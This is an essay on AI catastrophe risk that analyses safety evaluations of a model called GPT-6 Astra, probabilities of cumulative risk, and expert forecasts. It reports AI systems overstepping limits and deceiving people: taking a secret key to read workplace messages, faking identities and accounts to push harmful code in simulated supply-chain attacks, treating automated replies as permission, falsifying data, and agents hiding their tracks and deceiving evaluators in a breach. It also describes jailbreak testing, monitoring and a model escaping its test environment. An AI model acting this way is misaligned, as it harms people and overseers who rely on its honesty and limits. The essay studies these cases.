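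Inside the company, OpenAI encrypts copies of Astra, limits who can reach them and monitors everything the model does with software tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop a job. Each Astra model must pass tests of its behaviour and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's programmers can use it widely.

For customers, OpenAI added or strengthened several protections:

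- Astra itself refuses more dangerous requests. It refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.
- Separate software checks conversations about biology and cybersecurity, and blocks dangerous answers.
- If an account looks risky, Astra refuses a wider range of requests from it.
- A monitoring system looks for signs that Astra is doing something its user didn't want. It can often pause or end the conversation, but only after the work has begun, so some harm may already have happened.

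OpenAI also released Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities in stages. A small group of testers got access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completes 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to judge which flaws are urgent, but attackers could use them too, so vetting is an important safeguard. OpenAI also has to plan for criminals taking over a trusted user's account.

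Four private companies tried to find serious jailbreaks before the release and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. In SecureBio's tests, the protected model refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered the rest, about one in six, though those answers may not all have been dangerous.

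On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High in cybersecurity. GPT-6 models therefore do not all need the same level of protection.

### Whether Astra stays within its limits

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Most of the tests support this, but AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, in the last row of the table, does not.

| What the testers counted | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
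|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated programming tasks | OpenAI | 34 | 73 |
| Attacks on a decoy outside the authorised target | OpenAI | 0% | 48% |
| Attempts to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
| Attempts to get round warnings such as "access denied" | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Harmful side effects in office tasks, with the default rules | OpenAI | 3.0% | 8.0% |
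| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
| Completed supply-chain attacks in a simulation | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

OpenAI had Astra and Sol each redo, in a simulation, the last step of real tasks that its staff had given to AI programming agents. It flagged an action as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running program and used it to read workplace messages. Astra received a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks and Sol about once in 740, a difference too large to be chance. Neither model's actions looked like part of a larger plan against its users.

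OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about what the model was doing than Sol's did. The monitor that raised the flags relied on this reasoning, so it may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. The flags may therefore exaggerate the improvement, but they are still useful evidence because many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning.

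The 0% figure comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face breach. The models were given the hardest ExploitGym problems and could get the answer by attacking a decoy, a vulnerable service outside the assignment. Sol attacked the decoy in 48% of cases according to the launch announcement, and OpenAI's other figures for Sol, some from slightly different versions of the test, go up to 60%. Astra never attacked it. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on similar decoys, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in such a test doesn't show that a model will respect every limit.

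Apollo, which had only three days for testing, was even more cautious and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but it mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

### Why the British testers got a different result

AISI based its simulation on the recent incidents. It gave the models difficult hacking problems, told them earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if internet access had been left open by accident. Other AI models simulated everything beyond the test, so no real systems were at risk. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and got harmful code into simulated public software. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack.

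The 29.2% figure is from AISI's publication on 28 September. The system card, which came out earlier, gives a lower rate of 12% (60 of 499 runs) for instructions that didn't mention the internet. The two figures may come from different versions of the test. When AISI explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%).

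This test and OpenAI's decoy test both measure what a model does when it is stuck on a hacking problem and could make progress by attacking something outside its assignment. OpenAI's target was a service next to the test environment, while AISI's was other people's software on an apparently public internet. Astra could have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning a general rule against attacking outsiders.

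Unclear instructions explain much of Astra's behaviour, since clearer ones nearly eliminated the attacks. But they don't explain why Astra completed attacks more often than Sol with the same instructions. Part of the reason may be skill, because the 29.2% counts completed attacks, and a more capable model would score higher even if it was no more willing to attack. Skill is probably not the only reason, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than Sol.

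The AISI result is also hard to interpret because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it knows that no real people are involved, the result is much less worrying. But other companies' models had stated that their surroundings were fake before acting against real targets, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't reliably prevent real harm. Astra could also have behaved better in OpenAI's tests because it suspected they were simulated.

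Astra often asked for permission to attack, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In some runs it took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. A person available to say no might therefore have stopped many of the attacks, but companies often use agents so that nobody has to be available.

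AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. Together, the tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra breaks the rules of ordinary office and programming work less often than Sol. They don't support the broader claim that Astra is safer on hard cybersecurity tasks with unclear limits, where a model at the Critical level could do the most damage.

### GPT-6.1 and the models that companies haven't released

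The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* that OpenAI suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its safeguards might not be enough for later models. This is some evidence that the company will hold back a model when it has doubts, even under competitive pressure. But withholding GPT-6.1 didn't stop capability from rising for long, because OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra had needed.

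On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

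Employees know things about these models that outsiders don't, but published tests would be more useful than their views for estimating the probability of catastrophe. The report matters because public test results may lag well behind the most dangerous existing models, but it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is unsafe.

### How the evidence changed the four factors

The evidence raised the probability of the first factor, that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, by very different amounts for each route. The increase is large for cyberattacks, since Astra always broke into a network that Sol failed to breach in every attempt. But breaking into one unmonitored network falls far short of causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For biology, the evidence on inventing new threats hardly changed between Sol and Astra. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that models have become better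 at speeding up AI research, though neither that study nor OpenAI's tests found a model that can do the research alone.

The second factor, whether someone attempts an attack, needs separate estimates for misuse and loss of control. A break-in costs $168 and takes less than a day, so anyone who got an unprotected model of this kind could try many targets, which raises the likely number of misuse attempts. The decoy test and the fall in serious flags are reasons to lower the estimated probability that the model begins an attack itself, while AISI's simulation is a reason to raise it. The July incidents make it unreasonable to treat such attempts as purely hypothetical, so anyone who had put their probability close to zero should raise it.

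Whether safeguards fail depends heavily on the attacker's persistence. On a single try at a cyber jailbreak, Astra's refusals fail about a fifth as often as Sol's. Over ten independent tries, though, Astra's 59% chance of letting at least one through compares with

1 − 0.59^10 ≈ 99.5%

for Sol, an improvement of only 1.7 times. Even this is generous to Astra, because OpenAI built the test partly from attacks that had worked on earlier models. Astra also solved 2.5 times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol. Treating these crude measures as if they were the first and third factors gives

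2.5 / 1.7 ≈ 1.5

so better refusals would not fully make up for the greater skill. OpenAI's other layers of protection could change that result, but their combined failure rate isn't public. For loss of control, weaker monitorability raises the chance that nobody notices in time, while wider monitoring lowers it.

The risk also extends beyond Astra to other models of its class, because OpenAI's safeguards apply only to OpenAI's models. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with Astra's skill would arrive between January and April 2027, and its users could remove its refusals.

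There is least evidence on the fourth factor, whether the damage would be beyond recovery. People contained the July incidents, but these were small, and a skilled attacker with an Astra-class model might cause far more harm before anyone responded. Defenders can use such models too. Astra wrote reports and repairs for the flaws it found in OpenAI's experiments, and OpenAI sent the findings to the software makers. For cyberattacks, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on whether organisations can install repairs within hours, as the British security agency now recommends. On the AI research route, the faster progress METR found makes recovery harder, because a company whose models improve almost twice as fast has about half as long to notice a problem with one generation before it builds the next.

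## How risk accumulates over releases, and what an uneventful release proves

OpenAI released at least six other models between August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, and its competitors released more. Even if each model is probably safe, a small risk taken many times can add up to a large one. If every release has the same probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

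1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance of getting through all of them.

Häggström had this in mind when he warned against applying Aaronson's 2% limit to one release at a time. He expected humanity to be more likely extinct than alive after "a few dozen releases" at that level. The formula agrees with him:

1 − 0.98^34 ≈ 49.7%

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 50.7%

If each release independently carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would become more likely than not by the 35th release. The leading companies would reach that number in about 16 months if together they released one model every two weeks. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would require a risk of no more than about one in 1,700 per release.

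At Miller's one in 10,000 per release, the total risk over a hundred releases is 0.995%, close to the 1% given by multiplying the risk by the number of releases. Multiplying works as long as the total is small. At 2% per release, it would give 70% after 35 releases, which is much too high.

### Tallinn's five or six generations

Tallinn made a calculation of this kind in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He pointed out that the world would eventually run out of computing power, so there could not be thousands of tenfold increases. He thought there could probably be "something like 5 or 6" more, and that by then we would be more likely dead than not.

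His single figure of 7% doesn't support this. Six steps at 7% give

1 − 0.93^6 ≈ 35%

and it takes ten steps to pass 50%. For five or six to be enough, each step would need a risk of about 11 to 13%. That is close to 12.5%, the average risk that his full range of 1 to 50% implies. At 12.5% a step, the total is 49% after five steps and 55% after six. Tallinn's conclusion therefore fits his range better than it fits the single figure he took from it.

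Using 12.5% at every step assumes that each generation's risk is drawn independently from the range. Suppose instead that every generation has the same unknown rate. The cumulative risk then takes nine steps to pass 50%, because surviving the early steps is evidence that the rate is low. A rate of 50% would probably have killed everyone within the first two or three steps. People still alive after eight steps should conclude that the rate is probably near the bottom of the range, and their expected risk for the ninth step would be about 5%.

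| Assumption about each tenfold step | Total risk after six steps | Steps needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 6% | 69 |
| Always 7% | 35% | 10 |
| Unknown but fixed, between 1 and 50% | 43% | 9 |
| Fresh draw from 1 to 50% each time | 55% | 6 |
| Always 50% | 98% | 2 |

The same effect appears in research on how people and animals value delayed rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of an animal storing food that a rival might steal. If the animal knows the daily risk of theft, the expected value of the store falls by the same percentage every day. If it doesn't know the risk, it should average over the possible rates, and the daily percentage drop in expected value then shrinks over time.

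Neither version quite fits AI. Successive generations share training methods and safety techniques, so surviving one is some evidence about the next. But a new generation may also have abilities that no earlier model had. If the risk rises with ability, the cumulative risk could reach 50% sooner than it would at a fixed rate. At Tallinn's pace of one step every 6 to 18 months, six steps from spring 2023 would end between 2026 and 2032, and ten would end between 2028 and 2038.

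### What counts as one release

The formula depends on the number of releases, and companies now ship new versions every few weeks. In late September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi thought the release cycle had become too fast and that OpenAI could skip a version without much harm.

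A count of releases misses some occasions when a model could do harm. The Hugging Face breach, for example, came from a test inside OpenAI. The count would also leave out GPT-6.1, though OpenAI's staff had trained and tested it.

Counting every new version as a separate gamble can also exaggerate the risk. OpenAI hopes to train GPT-6.1's base model further and turn it into later GPT-6 models. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a base model has a hidden flaw, and that each version built on a flawed one has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each version then carries a 1% risk. Ten independent models at 1% would give a total of 9.6%, but ten versions of this one base model give

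2% × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 2%

because in 98% of cases there is no flaw for any of them to share. Similar models from different companies may share weaknesses too, if the companies use similar data and training methods.

The risk assigned to a release should also depend on how large a step it is. Someone might put the risk at 10% for the whole generation from GPT-5 to GPT-6. If OpenAI makes that advance in ten small releases, each should get about 1%. Applying 10% to each would produce a total of 65%. Tallinn avoided this problem by counting tenfold increases in compute, so a minor update adds almost nothing. But his unit misses gains that come from better methods. Counting large steps in measured ability would fit the argument better than counting releases or compute, although people would disagree about where each step begins.

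### What ten quiet releases can tell us

A release that causes no catastrophe is evidence of safety, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. For two estimates of the risk per release, the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an uneventful release under the first estimate divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds a person gave the first estimate over the second before the release by this ratio gives their updated odds.

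For a risk of 1% against a risk of one in 10,000, one uneventful release gives

0.99 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.99

and ten give about 0.905. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely would still put 47.5% on the higher one after ten quiet releases. It would take about 230 to cut its odds to a tenth. The commenter who put GPT-5 at 1% and Miller, who put it at 0.01%, both expected nothing terrible to happen, so GPT-5's release could not settle their disagreement.

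Uneventful releases are much stronger evidence against an estimate of 50%. One halves the odds of that estimate relative to Miller's figure, and ten reduce them by a factor of about 1,000. Tallinn's full range falls between these cases. Someone who believed the rate was fixed but unknown within that range should lower their average estimate for the next step from 12.5% to about 9% after surviving two steps.

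Ten uneventful releases rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 26% per release. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take 299 releases, and above one in 10,000 about 30,000, so counting uneventful releases will never confirm Miller's estimate.

### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Some researchers have argued that survival is misleading evidence about risk, because nobody can observe their own extinction. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model of natural disasters to argue that people tend to underestimate the true risk for this reason. In an invented example, disaster strikes 50 of 100 planets, and life survives on only 5 of those 50. Observers then exist on 55 planets, of which 5 have had a disaster. An observer who surveyed those 55 planets would find disasters on 9% of them, though the true rate was 50%.

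In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that this effect exists but argues that it cancels out. He points out that survival is more likely if disasters are rare, so a long run of survival is evidence for a low rate, which offsets the bias from the missing histories. Thomas compares this to flipping a coin to find out how often it lands heads. After 1,000 tails in a row, the person flipping should conclude that heads is very unlikely, even if heads would have killed them.

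Thomas thinks humanity's position needs its own analysis, and his gives the same answer as for an ordinary coin. He also explains why the opposite view is tempting, using the example of people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher chose them because they had reached that age, their survival is no evidence about the diet. But if the researcher had picked people at random when they were young and all of them reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet.

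I think Thomas has the better argument, because evidence should be judged by how probable it is under each estimate, and a quiet year is more probable if the models are safe. The dispute also affects only disasters that would leave no observers. If GPT-5 had caused a cyberattack that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, many people would still have been alive to observe it.

### Why tests are stronger evidence

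Most dangerous models would probably not end the world on any given occasion, so the fact that one didn't tells us little about how dangerous it was. A good test looks for the danger directly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is able to take over, and a 10% chance that it would do so if it could, for a total risk of 1%. The model comes out and nothing happens. The chance that it had the ability falls only to

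(10% × 90%) / 99% ≈ 9.1%

and the estimated risk from an equally capable successor is still about 0.9%.

Now suppose testers examine the model before its release. Their test identifies a model with this ability 80% of the time, and wrongly flags a model without it 5% of the time. If the model looks weak, the chance that it has the ability falls to 2.3% and the risk to about 0.23%. If it looks able, the chance rises to 64% and the risk to 6.4%. All the inputs are invented, but even this fairly unreliable test changes the estimate much more than the uneventful release did. METR's measurements of GPT-5 were therefore better evidence of its safety than the uneventful months that followed.

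A record without catastrophes is an especially poor guide to the safety of stronger models. Häggström accepts that no model released by August 2025 had caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this mostly to the models not yet being capable enough to seriously strain the companies' testing procedures. If he is right, the record up to then provides very little evidence about whether those procedures would stop a model that could do serious damage.

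Test results also make it reasonable for people to become more worried before anyone gets hurt. Carlsmith, who wrote about this in 2023, starts from a general rule: a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. In the example above, the model has a 12.5% chance of looking able and an 87.5% chance of looking weak, and

12.5% × 6.4% + 87.5% × 0.23% ≈ 1%

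which is the original estimate. It follows that someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%.

Carlsmith adds that people can still expect to become somewhat more worried. If someone is 80% sure that AGI will arrive by a certain date, and thinks it would carry a 5% risk, their total risk estimate is 4%. They should expect that estimate to rise to 5% if AGI arrives by then, with a 20% chance that it falls to zero instead. But someone who was already certain that GPT-6 could break into well-protected systems should not become more afraid when it proves able to. The latest models had surprised Carlsmith at a gut level even when he had expected them intellectually, and he wanted people to worry in advance.

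### Disasters that nobody has noticed yet

An uneventful release counts as evidence only to the extent that a disaster would have become visible by now, and a model that had secretly copied itself might go unnoticed for years. Suppose someone put the risk from a release at 50%, and thinks that only one in five such disasters would show within a year. The chance of a quiet year is then

1 − 50% × 20% = 90%

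instead of 50%. After that year, the chance that disaster is already on its way falls only from 50% to about 44%.

The Hugging Face breach makes concealment by AI models harder to dismiss. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents took part, according to 444's *Az Open AI biztonsági okok miatt nem meri közzétenni a Chat GPT* (2026). They worked together, put considerable resources into hiding their tracks and tried to deceive OpenAI's evaluation system. People still found out, but an attack on another company by so many agents is hard to hide, and a single careful copy of a model would leave fewer traces.

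The obvious weakness of this argument is that someone could use it to defend almost any estimate indefinitely. The person in the example should therefore say in advance what they expect to find and when. A hidden copy needs computers and electricity that somebody has to pay for. If investigators look for unexplained computing bills or network traffic and find none, that should lower the estimate more than another quiet month would.

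### The false-alarm argument

Even someone who puts the risk at 1% expects most releases to be harmless, so anyone who campaigns against a particular model will probably appear to have been wrong. An opponent of an early pause raised this objection in the discussion of *AI pause can be the best course of action*, suggesting that GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 might all turn out harmless. If huge, well-publicised campaigns failed to stop each of them, the opponent argued, pausing AI could become a "laughing stock", and nobody would listen when a dangerous model arrived. Gloor, who had argued for a pause, agreed that timing was an important part of the question.

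The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks people greatly exaggerate what current AI can do, has a similar fear. He writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI have also made governments more eager to have it.

OpenAI gave an early example of a premature warning when it decided not to release the full version of GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-5, because people might misuse it. Willison notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20, and much larger ones were freely available. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when it made the decision, still believed that well-founded forecasts of harm would come true at some point, but he thought people had a poor record of predicting when.

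Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known reply in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that something *may* happen now is not a failed prediction if it happens later.

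He is right about warnings of that kind, but a doctor who had said that 100 mg would certainly kill the patient would deserve to lose credibility. The same distinction applies to AI. When critics claimed that predictions about AI danger had already failed, one reader of Astral Codex Ten asked for a link to one, having seen only bare assertions or posts that were consistent with what had happened. Miller, who said "very unlikely", did not make a failed prediction, but a campaign that told the public GPT-5 would probably kill them would have.

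How the public reacts to an uneventful release is a separate question from what the release proves. One participant in another discussion pointed to the campaign to keep American net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In this participant's view, almost all of the campaigners' specific predictions failed, but the people who made them faced no serious consequences. Another participant said that AI would keep becoming more impressive, so the public would not conclude that the danger had passed.

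The objection should worry campaigners more if the model they want to stop is less risky. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of stopping GPT-5, but if it fails, people are one percentage point less likely to stop a later model that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The possibility of failure then adds about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. If GPT-5's risk is one in 10,000, the campaign removes only 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of what it adds. If GPT-5's risk is 1%, the campaign removes about as much risk as it adds. But Miller was protesting partly to build a movement that could grow later. If he was right that starting early helps, a failed campaign could make it easier to stop the later model, and the objection would become an argument for protesting.

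### The record since August 2025

No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The opponent of an early pause had imagined this outcome for GPT-5, and it has held so far for GPT-6 too.

For most of two years, people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Many of them didn't change their minds. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, and found them still worried.

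Then the public mood changed within about two months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, other companies disclosed similar incidents, and Coxon's resignation post in September reached more than 170 million views. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Coxon thought people responded because they had seen the cyberattacks. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown, although President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Years of apparently false alarms had not made the public ignore warnings permanently, but people listened only after visible incidents, and a dangerous model might not cause any in time.

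These incidents also change what the record says about risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and government websites did nothing close to catastrophic damage, but such break-ins are more likely in a world where models are dangerous. Suppose they had an 80% chance of happening if the risk per release is 1%, and a 30% chance if it is one in 10,000. Combining them with ten uneventful releases gives

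(0.8 / 0.3) × 0.905 ≈ 2.4

so someone who began undecided between the two estimates would now put about 71% on the higher one. The inputs are invented, and a person who thinks the incidents were equally likely in both cases should ignore them. But the near misses can easily outweigh the absence of a catastrophe, because ten quiet releases are such weak evidence.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, drew the opposite lesson from the record up to December 2025. He criticised two 2025 publications that, in his summary, say superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He objected that the developments they rely on had not appeared. Their absence is better evidence than the absence of a disaster, because those developments should come first. But a 95% chance of disaster spread evenly over ten years still leaves about a 90% chance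 that the first year is quiet. El Louadi also wrote before the break-ins and before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Some warnings led to precautions, which makes the record even harder to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release and gave only about 50 vetted organisations access. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws and had escaped from its test environment. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* concluded that the threat was probably real, partly because holding the model back cost Anthropic revenue. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, since few people could use the model. For the same reason, people still disagree about whether expensive repairs prevented a disaster from the year 2000 computer bug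 or there was little to prevent.

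## Why people worried about AI still disagree about current models

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. But in the same post, quoted in FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

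Others who fear AI also treat current models separately from future ones. None of the people discussed below seems to have published a probability that GPT-6 Astra, or another model of its class, will cause a catastrophe. Their figures are for AI as a whole.

### Estimates made in 2026

Paul Christiano has given the most detailed figures. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He was writing about a permanent loss of control, after which he thought most people could die. The two figures imply that he expects the risk to grow. If the world gets through the first year, the risk over the following two is

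1 − 0.85 / 0.96 ≈ 11.5%

or about 6% per year.

In November, Christiano opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In a takeover, AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person fighting the American military. Christiano thought the chance of this would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast.

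He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, as Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This is consistent with September's 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. His estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating is a clearer sign of growing worry. It rose from 50% to about two thirds in two months, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), though he had low confidence in the data.

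Christiano's 4% covers every model that any company runs during the year, including models that nobody had built in September. It is therefore a rough upper limit on his estimate of the chance that Astra itself escapes human control, and that estimate is probably much lower.

Coxon gave no probability, but wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) objected that Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down and gave no specific examples of negligence. Coxon's post is therefore evidence of how an insider felt about the race to superintelligence, but we learn little from it about any model on sale.

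Tallinn no longer likes to give a figure, because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and a colleague in late April 2026, he said only that humanity would be "like 80, 80% doomed or something" if he stopped working on the problem. Spread over six tenfold increases in compute, that would be about 24% per step, within his 2023 range of 1 to 50%. He thought people could still switch AI off because it could not yet build and maintain its own infrastructure.

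The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, the project reported that its forecasts had barely changed, but on 10 November it moved them much earlier. In the November update, all the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

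Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, has been more reluctant to give numbers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, argued that AI's abilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off, but gave no odds of disaster. The report's 2026 edition, published before Astra, concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

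| Person or group | Later AI | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Low risk |
| Christiano | 4% risk of losing control within a year, 15% within three | No separate figure |
| Coxon | Could kill everyone by 2030 | No figure |
| Tallinn (April) | About 80% doomed if he stopped working on it | Still dependent on people |
| AI Futures Project | 35 to 65% chance of beating top experts at nearly everything before 2028 | No figure for risk |
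| Bengio | No figure | Unable to cause loss of control, in the 2026 edition of his report |
| PauseAI (April) | A model will eventually be an existential threat | Not an existential threat |

### An attempt to make both sides agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out.

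The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. In an earlier forecasting tournament, all of them had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

The sceptics began by reading essays on why AI might be dangerous. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

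| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of this small change came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4.

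The researchers found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreements about the near future didn't explain much of it either. One of the questions whose answer would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

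The groups differed much more about the long run. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing.

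The two groups also disagreed about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

AI has progressed faster since 2023 than the sceptics expected. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. A sceptic who still gives the bad outcomes a 30% chance but now expects the changes this century should be much closer to the concerned group. But faster progress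 doesn't show that AI will have deadly goals or that society will fail to respond.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

METR's case for GPT-5 depended partly on the model's abilities fitting a trend, which is less reassuring to someone who expects the next step to be a leap. People who expect smooth progress can also be very worried. Christiano has long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He is alarmed now because progress, though gradual, has become so fast. He cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and do about 40% now.

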